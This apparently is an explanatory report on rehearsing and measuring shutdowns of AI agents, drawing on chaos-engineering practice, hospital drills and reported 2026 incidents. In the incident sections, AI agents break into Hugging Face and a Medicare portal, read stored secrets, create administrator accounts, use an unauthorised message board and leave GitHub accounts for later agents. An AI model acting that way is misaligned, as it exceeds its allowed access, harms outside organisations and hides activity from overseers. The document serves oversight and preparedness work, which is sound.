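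In Tsipursky's drill for broadband companies, the test agent gets a login that expires at a set time, and any task it delegates has the same limit. The operator withdraws permission well before then, because otherwise he couldn't tell whether his order had ended the agent's access or the login had expired. Tsipursky also suggests having an outside evaluator verify that access has ended, even if the service provider reports no problems.

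Investigators need records that the agents can't alter. The security executive writing in TechRadar recommends using the logs of the systems an agent acts on, and treating the agent's own account as a claim to be verified. In the logistics example, the investigator would ignore the main screen and check the shipping service's own list of change requests, where the second agent's orders would appear.

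Waiting to see whether anything else happens is a poor substitute. Suppose that one overlooked agent acts at random moments, on average once every *T* hours. The chance of seeing no activity from it for *t* hours is

e^(−*t*/*T*)

If the agent acts once a day on average, there is a 96% chance that it will do nothing in the first hour after the order, even if it still can. An operator who sees no activity in that hour has therefore learned almost nothing. To have a 95% chance of catching the agent, someone would have to watch for about three days (*T* × ln 20, where *T* is the average time between actions). An agent waiting for a particular event, such as the monthly payroll, could stay quiet for even longer. The operator could instead try each of the revoked logins, which might take a few minutes.

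### Companies that break their own systems

Software companies have tested working systems in this way for years. Since 2006, Google has run a programme called DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing), in which teams disable parts of the company's systems to find out what else stops working.

Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a test in which engineers blocked access to one database out of about a hundred to find out which services depended on it. Within minutes, people inside and outside Google lost access to important systems. The engineers called off the test and tried to undo the change, but the procedure for doing so didn't work. They restored access by another method within an hour.

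Engineers had reviewed the plan thoroughly and expected the test to affect very little. Nobody noticed that the undo procedure was faulty, because nobody had tried it, and it failed when people needed it. Google afterwards required its teams to test their undo procedures before any exercise on that scale.

Netflix has a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off the company's servers at random. In September 2014 Amazon, which hosts Netflix, had to restart many of its machines for an urgent security fix. Netflix's engineers reported that 218 of the more than 2,700 servers they used for one type of database restarted, and 22 of those didn't come back. Netflix's software replaced them, and customers had no interruption. The engineers credited their regular practice with Chaos Monkey, but they had no similar company that hadn't practiced this way for comparison.

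These exercises mostly test whether a service keeps working after it loses a part, while a stand-down drill tests whether the AI system has actually stopped. Trying a procedure before relying on it is still good practice for AI. But good results from these exercises are weaker evidence that an AI shutdown would work, because an AI system may look for another way to finish its task, which a failed database doesn't do.

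### Cost, outages and unrealistic drills

Live drills take engineers' time and can cause the kind of disruption they are meant to prevent, as Google's test did. Critics of AI kill switches also worry about disruption. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says that suddenly losing access to a model could disrupt businesses' work overnight. According to the article, smaller companies are at greater risk because they are likely to depend on the same few models.

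Barlet was talking about a developer cutting off its customers, a much bigger step than a drill, but his argument is also a reason to hold drills. A company that couldn't operate without its AI system should find this out in a planned drill, when engineers are ready to turn the system back on. If it finds out in an emergency, whoever has stop authority may hesitate because nobody knows what else will fail. The opinion piece in Eurasia Review calls on defence programmes to show that their staff can continue essential work without the AI.

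Some systems are too important to interrupt for practice. A hospital shouldn't switch off its ambulance-scheduling agent for a drill. It could run the drill on a copy with invented patients, but this would miss any connection the engineers forgot to copy.

The objection that drills are unrealistic is harder to answer. The test agent is harmless and has no reason to resist, so it may stop when a misbehaving agent would not. Capable models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. One answer is to test the controls rather than the agent's obedience. Engineers could write a simple script that ignores the order to stop and keeps trying every login it had before the shutdown. If any login still works, the shutdown has failed, even if the company's real agents are cooperative.

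Such a script tests only the ways around a shutdown that its writers know about. Passing the drill would usefully show that those are blocked, but a capable agent might find another.

### How people stopped real agents in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a real emergency in July 2026. It had given AI agents a hacking challenge and internet access. Between 25 and 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had terminated all the runs and isolated the machines.

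Staff responded quickly, but the activity had already been going on for about three days. AISI had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran, so the alert came from its general security tools. Responding twice as fast would have saved half an hour at most.

OpenAI took much longer over the incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In its technical report, OpenAI gives an unusually detailed timeline, which includes several missed opportunities:

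- On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call responders advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that somebody had taken control of it. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' logins.
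- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were involved.

On 19 July another alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation five hours and 34 minutes later, at 17:37. OpenAI doesn't explain the gap. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created a new administrator account. Stopping the runs on 19 July helped protect OpenAI's own systems, but the break-in at Hugging Face had ended six days earlier.

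The third case involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. On 18 June (early 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a government portal for Medicare statistics. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs. It notified the Australian government on 10 September.

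| Incident | Time to notice | Time to decide and stop | What was left to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | About three days | Under an hour | Remove what the agents had left online |
| OpenAI, alert of 27 June | Over a month after agents first used the message board | Eight days until the service went offline, after a decision not to stop the run | Check that it was safe to resume |
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | Eight days from the first break-in to the alert of 19 July | Five and a half hours until responders began stopping the runs | Remove accounts and find remaining copies of the model |
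| OpenAI, Medicare | Up to 55 days | Not stated | Warn the Australian government, which took about four more weeks |

Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI also stopped a training run after an incident on 20 September, but the company doesn't appear to have published how long its staff took to notice the problem or stop the run.

### The slowest step

In the AISI, Hugging Face and Medicare cases, noticing the problem took far longer than deciding and stopping, where the times are known. At Hugging Face, about 97% of the time from the first break-in until responders began stopping runs on 19 July passed before the alert. TechRadar reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. These cases leave out incidents that nobody noticed, so the typical delay may be longer.

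Tabletop exercises give staff little practice at noticing that something is wrong, so better monitoring would probably have helped more in these cases than better-rehearsed staff. Since the attack, OpenAI has expanded its use of software that checks its models' reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. The company claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It based that estimate on a known incident, so the monitoring may give less warning of the next one. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches.

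The 27 June alert is different because people noticed something and then judged that they could carry on. Participants can practise this kind of judgement in a tabletop exercise. Agents in a hacking evaluation are supposed to hack something, so suspicious activity is easy to explain away. But no customer depends on a test run, so stopping one causes relatively little disruption, and even a small probability of serious harm would have justified it. An organiser could show participants an alert like the one OpenAI's responders received and ask what they would do, without revealing the outcome.

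A roleplay could also recreate the problem of 26 May, when one team knew something that the people responsible for incidents didn't. OpenAI writes that even in early July, those leaders were not aware of the message board or its significance. The organiser could tell someone playing a researcher about the board and see whether the information reaches the incident lead. Participants would probably share it sooner than busy colleagues would, because they would know they were in an exercise, so it would be worrying if the information still didn't reach the lead.

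The restart on 7 July needed a live test. OpenAI had rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses it knew about, but the agents found a different one within about a day. People discussing the fixes could have agreed that they sounded adequate, but they could have learned more by having a red team (people or AI systems that attack a system to find its weaknesses) try the rebuilt service before the restart.

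### Three alerts at the weekend

All three of OpenAI's alerts came at a weekend. The first was on Saturday 27 June, the second was on Sunday 5 July, the day after American Independence Day, and the third was at about 5 a.m. on Sunday 19 July in San Francisco, where the company is based. AISI's alert came on a Tuesday morning.

OpenAI may well have had staff awake in other time zones, and its systems were much harder to search than AISI's test machines, so the day of the week may explain little of the difference between one hour and five and a half hours. Still, most tabletops take place during office hours with everyone in the room, so they leave out any delay a weekend adds. A company could measure this delay by sending staff an unannounced test page early on a Sunday. The main drawback would be some annoyance.

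OpenAI has since introduced a time limit. When the new monitoring raises a severe alert, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule is sensible because people who are unsure no longer have to justify a pause. Under this rule, the pause after the 19 July alert would have been due at 12:33 UTC, about two hours before agents read the stored secrets.

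Sometimes 30 minutes will be too long. On 11 July, the agents posted Hugging Face's login details on their message board 26 minutes after first taking confidential data from its systems. The 30 minutes also start only when the page arrives, and OpenAI aims to send a notification within 30 minutes of the monitoring detecting something. The company is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

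A tabletop exercise could help staff get used to the rule, especially to pausing when they think the alert is probably false. A live drill would show whether they can pause everything they need to.

### How OpenAI and AISI finished the job

The shutdown on 19 July took more work after the order was given. In the first hours of the next day, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. In a discussion, participants could replace all of that work with a sentence such as "we revoke their access".

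By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that it had shut down everything running the family of models mainly responsible for the attack. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint, a version of a model saved during training. It had been handling little traffic, which may be why nobody had noticed it. OpenAI doesn't suggest that it did any harm. But the reports of a complete shutdown were wrong for six days, even though staff from across the company and outside experts were working on the response.

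Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs in so many places that people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down. OpenAI had trouble with one family of models that only a few of its staff used. A stand-down drill could test whether responders can find every copy if the organiser secretly started an extra one beforehand and left it off the responders' list.

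One of AISI's agents had left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. The first agent therefore still had influence after its run ended. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there, because no command on AISI's own machines could have done so.

### Warning the people affected

In the Medicare case, the agent had finished long before OpenAI discovered what it had done. The urgent task was to warn the Australian government, whose own systems had also failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

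OpenAI emailed an address for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the message almost 36 hours later. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the inbox was prone to hoaxes and that staff checked it only once a day. The prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email.

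In a tabletop exercise, a participant would probably say "we notify the government", and the scenario would move on as if someone had read the message. The discussion could still expose part of the problem if someone asked who at the agency would receive the warning and how soon the company had to send it. The company could also easily run a real test by sending the agency a message marked as a test and recording how long it takes to get an answer from somebody who can act on it.

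### Did earlier drills help?

Neither OpenAI nor AISI appears to credit an earlier exercise with improving its response. AISI says it identified the behaviour through its own procedures but doesn't mention whether staff had rehearsed them. OpenAI promised safety drills in 2023, but its account of July 2026 doesn't make clear whether anyone involved had taken part in one. Both may have rehearsed and left it out, so these cases are not evidence that drills fail.

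Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* calls for a common format for reporting near-misses, which would cover the agent's task, the limit it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. It would help to add when the activity began, when people noticed it, ordered a stop and confirmed the stop, and whether they had practised. With enough reports, others could check whether organisations that hold drills stop their agents sooner.

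## How could one measure whether an exercise made people readier?

Reports from real incidents will accumulate slowly, so an organiser who wants to know soon whether an exercise worked has to test the participants, though it is easier to give them a questionnaire. In *Multi-stakeholder disaster healthcare training as a figurine-based tabletop simulation*, 78 people in South India filled in a questionnaire before and after lectures and a tabletop exercise with miniature figures. Scores rose in all three groups, including on a section about operational response. But answers to questions about responding are weak evidence about behaviour, the level Kirkpatrick put above learning.

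An unannounced live drill would give much better evidence. Most experience measuring drills comes from hospitals and nuclear power. Their methods would work well at AI companies, because counting and sampling work the same way everywhere, but their success rates don't apply to AI companies.

### What to count

| Measure | How to get it in a live drill | How it can mislead by itself |
|---|---|---|
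| Time from first sign to decision | Time the order from the moment the organiser plants the sign | It leaves out teams that never decide |
| Share of teams that stop when they should | Plant activity that justifies a stop | A team that stops at every alarm scores 100% |
| Share of teams that stop when they should not | Plant an odd but harmless action | A team that ignores every alarm scores a perfect 0% |
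| Time to a confirmed stop | Time the independent check that nothing is running and no login works | A quick stop may follow days of unnoticed activity |
| Retention | Repeat the measures months later | Staff and systems may have changed too |

*Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) describes drills in which actors went to American hospitals and clinics with a cough, fake pink eye and a story about a sick duck in Central Park. Staff were supposed to suspect bird flu, give the patient a mask within one minute and isolate them within ten. In 44 of 73 drills, staff both masked and isolated the patient, whether or not they met the time limits.

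The median times can mislead because they leave out patients who were never isolated. Emergency departments took a median of 9.5 minutes to isolate a patient and hospital outpatient clinics took 20, but the departments isolated only 24 of 42 patients, while the clinics isolated 16 of 19. Counting every patient, the two met the ten-minute target about equally often, with 29% isolated in time at the departments and 26% at the clinics. An AI company should likewise report the share of all teams that stopped the agents within the limit before reporting how fast the successful teams were.

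The definition of success matters just as much. *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* (Ali and Williams, 2019) counted a drill as a success if staff gave the patient a mask or referred them to the medical team as a possible infection risk. By that standard, New York health centres passed 49 of 50 drills. A shutdown drill that counted either an order to stop or a call to a manager as a success would probably produce similarly flattering results.

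### Why both kinds of error matter

Suppose that before training, teams stop the agents in 50% of the drills that call for it and in 10% of those that don't. After training, the figures are 70% and 30%. The organiser could truthfully report a 20-point improvement in the first figure, but the second also rose by 20 points, so the teams may just have become more willing to stop the agents in any drill.

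Psychologists who study detection separate the two with a measure called *d′*. It converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, *z*, and takes the difference:

*d′* = *z*(share stopping when they should) − *z*(share stopping when they should not)

Here *d′* falls from 1.28 to 1.05, so the trained teams are slightly worse at telling dangerous activity from harmless activity.

They may still be worth having. At the earlier costs of $2 million for an unnecessary stop and $50 million for failing to make a necessary one, the expected cost of errors per hundred alarms falls from $268 million to $204 million if ten of those alarms require a stop. If only one does, it rises from about $45 million to about $74 million. Working out which applies requires measuring both kinds of error and estimating how often alarms are real.

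### What predicted success in a cybersecurity exercise

The study closest to AI incidents uses records of what teams did in tabletop exercises. In *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026) analysed 23 teams from five sessions in the Czech Republic and Estonia. Most of the 76 participants were students. Teams had about 90 minutes to handle several simulated incidents through a web platform, which recorded every action and every email to the scenario's fictional characters. Vykopal, whose review found little research on assessing participants, co-wrote the study.

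Teams succeeded by reaching milestones, such as blocking a suspicious internet address. The researchers classified the milestones and the emails by Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks mental work from remembering facts up to creating something new. They scored the mismatch between the level a milestone required and the highest level in the team's emails: 0 for a match, 1 for neighbouring levels and 2 for anything further apart. If a milestone required judging whether to inform the authorities, a team that only asked somebody to send the access logs would score 2.

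Each point of mismatch multiplied the odds of reaching the milestone by 0.65. A team with a 50% chance when its emails matched would have about a 39% chance with a mismatch of 1 and 30% with a mismatch of 2. The association was real but weak, and the factors in the model explained only about 4% of the variation in success.

A statistical model that used the wording of the emails and the activity logs did much better. Given one milestone that a team reached and one that a team missed, it would rate the reached one as more likely about 80% of the time, compared with 54% for a model that used only the taxonomy. Such a model could eventually help a facilitator spot a struggling team. It is less useful for deciding what to teach, because the strongest predictors were mostly abstract numerical features of the text, which don't translate into advice.

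The study has other limitations. Borchers and colleagues treated a missing email as the largest mismatch, although some simple tasks needed no email. They also didn't analyse what team members said to each other. Most importantly, they measured success within the exercises and didn't separately test learning before and after. Their results give some evidence about which teams did well in a tabletop, but not about whether the tabletop made any of them better at handling an incident.

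### A trial of the 300-agent exercise

To measure whether an exercise made people readier, someone would need to compare trained teams with similar untrained ones. Such a trial could be based on the invented exercise with 300 coding agents.

Each team would have the same eight posts. The organisers would randomly assign half of the teams to the two-hour tabletop and the other half to two hours of reading the same playbook, including who has authority to stop the system and how to revoke an agent's access. Comparing the two groups would separate the effect of rehearsing from the effect of being told what to do.

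Three months later, every team would face an unannounced live drill on a replica system with 300 harmless agents. The cause and first sign of trouble would differ from those in the tabletop. A team would succeed if an independent check confirmed that all the agents had stopped within a limit fixed before the trial, say 30 minutes from the first sign. On another day, each team would get an alarm that didn't justify a stop. The order of the two drills would be random. The people scoring the drills wouldn't know which teams had done the tabletop.

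Everyone would also rate their own readiness straight after the training. The organisers could then check whether the teams that felt most prepared were the ones that stopped the agents, which would be the first direct evidence on that question for AI. Calm may be a poor guide to readiness. In *Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills*, emergency doctors who had just finished training performed best in a simulated case but also reported the most stress.

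A trial of training for vacuum-assisted deliveries has a similar design. *Comparison of a practice-based versus theory-based training program for conducting vacuum-assisted deliveries* retested people four to eight weeks after training. Those who had practised kept their skill scores, while the scores of those taught only theory fell. This is encouraging for live drills, but vacuum-assisted delivery is a manual skill, and a tabletop about AI agents may have more in common with the theory course.

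### How many teams?

Suppose that half of the teams in the reading group would stop the agents in time, and the organisers want to detect a rise to 70%. They choose the usual 5% two-sided test, so that an exercise with no effect would produce a false positive one time in 20. They also want 80% power, meaning that if the rise is real, the trial will detect it four times in five. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from those two choices, and the number of teams in each group is

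*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90.2

Rounding up gives 91 teams in each group, or 182 teams and 1,456 people. If a fifth of the teams broke up before the drill, the organisers would have to start with 114 in each group.

Each team counts as one observation because its members hear the same arguments and make one decision together. Twelve teams of eight people therefore give 12 observations rather than 96. If one engineer convinces her teammates that the alarm is false, their decision not to stop the system counts as a single failure.

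Measuring more things about each team helps less than one might expect. In the study by Borchers and colleagues, about a fifth of the variation that their measures left unexplained lay between teams, so a team that reached one milestone was likelier to reach others. With that much similarity, 18 results from one team carry roughly as much information as four results from different teams:

18 / (1 + 17 × 0.20) ≈ 4.1

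A small series of exercises therefore can't show much. Published IT exercises have had at most 108 trainees, enough for 13 teams of eight. Even a trial with ten teams in each group would have at best about a 15% chance of detecting a real rise from 50% to 70%, so a result of "no significant difference" wouldn't be a reason to abandon the exercise. The Delft flight experiment gave a clear result with 20 pilots only because the difference was very large.

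Even 182 teams might be too few to detect harm. If the tabletop doubled unnecessary stops from 10% to 20%, a trial of that size would have only about an even chance of detecting the increase. An 80% chance would take 197 teams in each group. The organisers might therefore find the benefit but miss the harm, so they should report how large an increase in unnecessary stops their results can't rule out.

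No AI company is likely to have 182 suitable teams, and teams in the same company share monitors and talk to each other. A government agency or an industry body would probably have to recruit many companies and assign each company as a whole, which would raise the number of teams needed.

### How long to wait before the drill

A three-month delay is reasonable but partly a guess. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that skill at managing an emergency patient's airway or using a defibrillator declines four to six months after training, while skill at inserting a dialysis catheter lasts for more than a year. Its sources differ on how much skill people lose. One found that trainee surgeons had completely lost a skill after six months without using it, while another review found no complete loss between four months and two years.

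The loss may not be steady either. In the study of emergency doctors, performance on rare procedures for children was 15% lower six months after training, then stayed about level for some time. By four years it had fallen to the level of untrained doctors. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners kept about 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors after a year, though the plausible range for the second figure is 25% to 92%.

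These are mostly manual skills, but stopping an AI system depends more on recognising a problem and remembering whom to call. Pilots lost much of this second kind of skill within four months. Researchers have done little to track how skills decline over time, even in medicine. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* found that most studies checked retention only to evaluate a course, and that most didn't explain the timing of their tests.

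The AI trial could do better by drilling some randomly chosen teams after three months and others after nine. Drilling the same teams twice would require fewer teams, but the first drill would refresh their memories.

The later drill should also come without warning. In *Effectiveness and Utility of Virtual Reality Simulation as an Educational Tool*, two groups who had been taught by different methods to take Covid-19 swabs performed equally well when tested again a month later. The researchers suspected that participants had expected a repeat of the first test and prepared for it.

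### What ten successful drills prove

A company that can't run a trial may still want to know how far to trust its team. Jackson (2008), in *The Problem of Measuring Emergency Preparedness*, called this "response reliability", or how certain people can be that a response system will work when they need it.

Suppose a team stops its agents in time in ten independent drills out of ten. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that perfect record is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The record becomes implausible when this chance drops below 5%, so the upper bound on the failure rate comes from solving

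(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A team that succeeds in ten drills out of ten could still have a failure rate of about one in four. That figure is a one-sided 95% upper bound, so the true rate may be much lower. The team would need 59 successes in a row to bring the bound down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%.

The health centres succeeded in 49 of 50 drills, which gives an upper bound of about 9% on their failure rate. That bound applies to the 41 centres as a group. Most of them can have had only one or two drills, so it is weak evidence about any particular centre.

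The drills also have to be independent and varied. Ten runs of the same scenario with the same night shift are closer to one drill than to ten. Foote, Styles and Quinn (2017) reported in *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* that hospitals in an earlier New York series passed 78% of 95 drills, but 19 of the 49 hospitals failed at least one. A hospital that stopped after its first pass might have missed its weakness.

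Software is much easier to test repeatedly than people. A script could try a revoked login every night and record 299 correct refusals in less than a year. A company can therefore get strong evidence about its shutdown mechanism but only modest evidence about the staff who have to use it.

### Cheaper designs

A company that plans to train all of its teams can stagger the training. With 24 teams, it might train three a month in a random order and hold unannounced drills for a few trained and untrained teams each month. A new monitor introduced in May would help both groups, so it wouldn't distort the comparison. The main weaknesses are that trained staff may share what they learned with untrained colleagues and that few untrained teams remain towards the end.

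Simply comparing results before and after an exercise doesn't show why they improved. In *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*, four Swiss hospital pharmacies each did two exercises at least four months apart. The average time to gather a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5, and the share of expected actions that staff completed rose from 69% to 84%. After the first exercise, three of the pharmacies wrote disaster plans and the fourth improved the one it had. The plans, the practice or familiarity with the exercise could explain the gains, and the difference matters to a company deciding whether to pay for another exercise.

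A simulator can produce more results from fewer teams. If each team faced 18 varied alarms, and its results were as similar to one another as the milestones in the cybersecurity study, one could use about 23 teams in each group instead of 91. A simulator is good for measuring how well people tell real alarms from false ones. It is poor for measuring how long they take to notice the first alarm, because people who have already had three alarms that morning expect a fourth.

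Organisers can also compare drills with real incidents. *Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems for Large-Scale Incident Operations* (Jackson, Faith and Willis, 2010) used after-action reports from real emergencies to quantify past responses. If an AI company recorded how long each step took in both drills and incidents, it might find that its staff decide as quickly in incidents as in drills but take far longer to confirm the stop.

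A real incident will rarely resemble the rehearsed one. *Preparedness Exercises 2.0* (Jackson and McKay, 2011) explores a way to focus exercises on likely problem areas, to make the results more useful for judging readiness for different incidents. For AI, this is a reason to time each step separately, because most shutdowns will involve finding the person with authority to stop the system, whatever the agents have done.

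### When people prepare for the test

Any measure that matters to managers gives them a reason to improve the score without improving readiness. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has dealt with this problem for decades. In drills, exercises and real events, it counts how often power-plant staff classify an emergency, notify the authorities and recommend protective action accurately and on time. A plant gets more oversight if its success rate over two years falls below 90%, and the regulator intervenes further if the rate falls below 70%.

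The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) acknowledges that a plant could use the same few people every year and coach them through "dress rehearsals" before the drill that counts. The regulator therefore also tracks whether at least 80% of the staff in key emergency posts take part in drills. An AI company could avoid testing the same few people by choosing the shift for each drill at random.

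Plants may also hold extra drills to raise their scores. The NRC came to see this as an advantage, because more drills mean more practice. That works only if the extra drills are as hard as the others, since a company could otherwise offset one serious failure with many easy successes.

The NRC also tracks unplanned emergency shutdowns of reactors, including those that operators order by hand. Some industry representatives warned that this could discourage operators from shutting down a reactor when they should. The NRC tried a replacement measure for six months but kept the original, partly because the replacement would probably have missed some shutdowns. An AI company needs to count unnecessary stops to judge its training, but it would be unwise to include that count in anyone's performance review.

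Staff can also prepare for the previous emergency, even when nobody is trying to cheat. In the 2016 New York drills, which involved patients who had recently travelled abroad, hospitals succeeded 88% of the time when staff asked about travel and 21% when they didn't. In the 2026 drills, the patient hadn't travelled. Staff asked about travel in 80% of cases, but at triage they asked about contact with sick or dead animals in only 10%. Similarly, if a company scores its staff on checking one particular log, they may check that log and miss the agent using another service.

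Relying on volunteers can also skew the results. In 2016, 49 of the 50 hospitals that Foote and colleagues invited took part, so the results were fairly representative of that group. The 2026 organisers couldn't say how many facilities had been invited. The best-prepared facilities may have been the keenest to join, in which case the success rate across the region is even lower than 60%. A randomised trial of volunteers still makes a fair comparison, because both groups consist of volunteers, but the result may not apply to companies that wouldn't have signed up.

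AI systems also change faster than hospitals do. If a company replaced its agents and their permissions after the seventh of its ten successful drills, only the last three tested the current arrangement. Three successes in three drills leave an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate. The earlier seven still have some value, since people may still know how to judge an alarm and whom to call. The company should record which version of the system each drill used.
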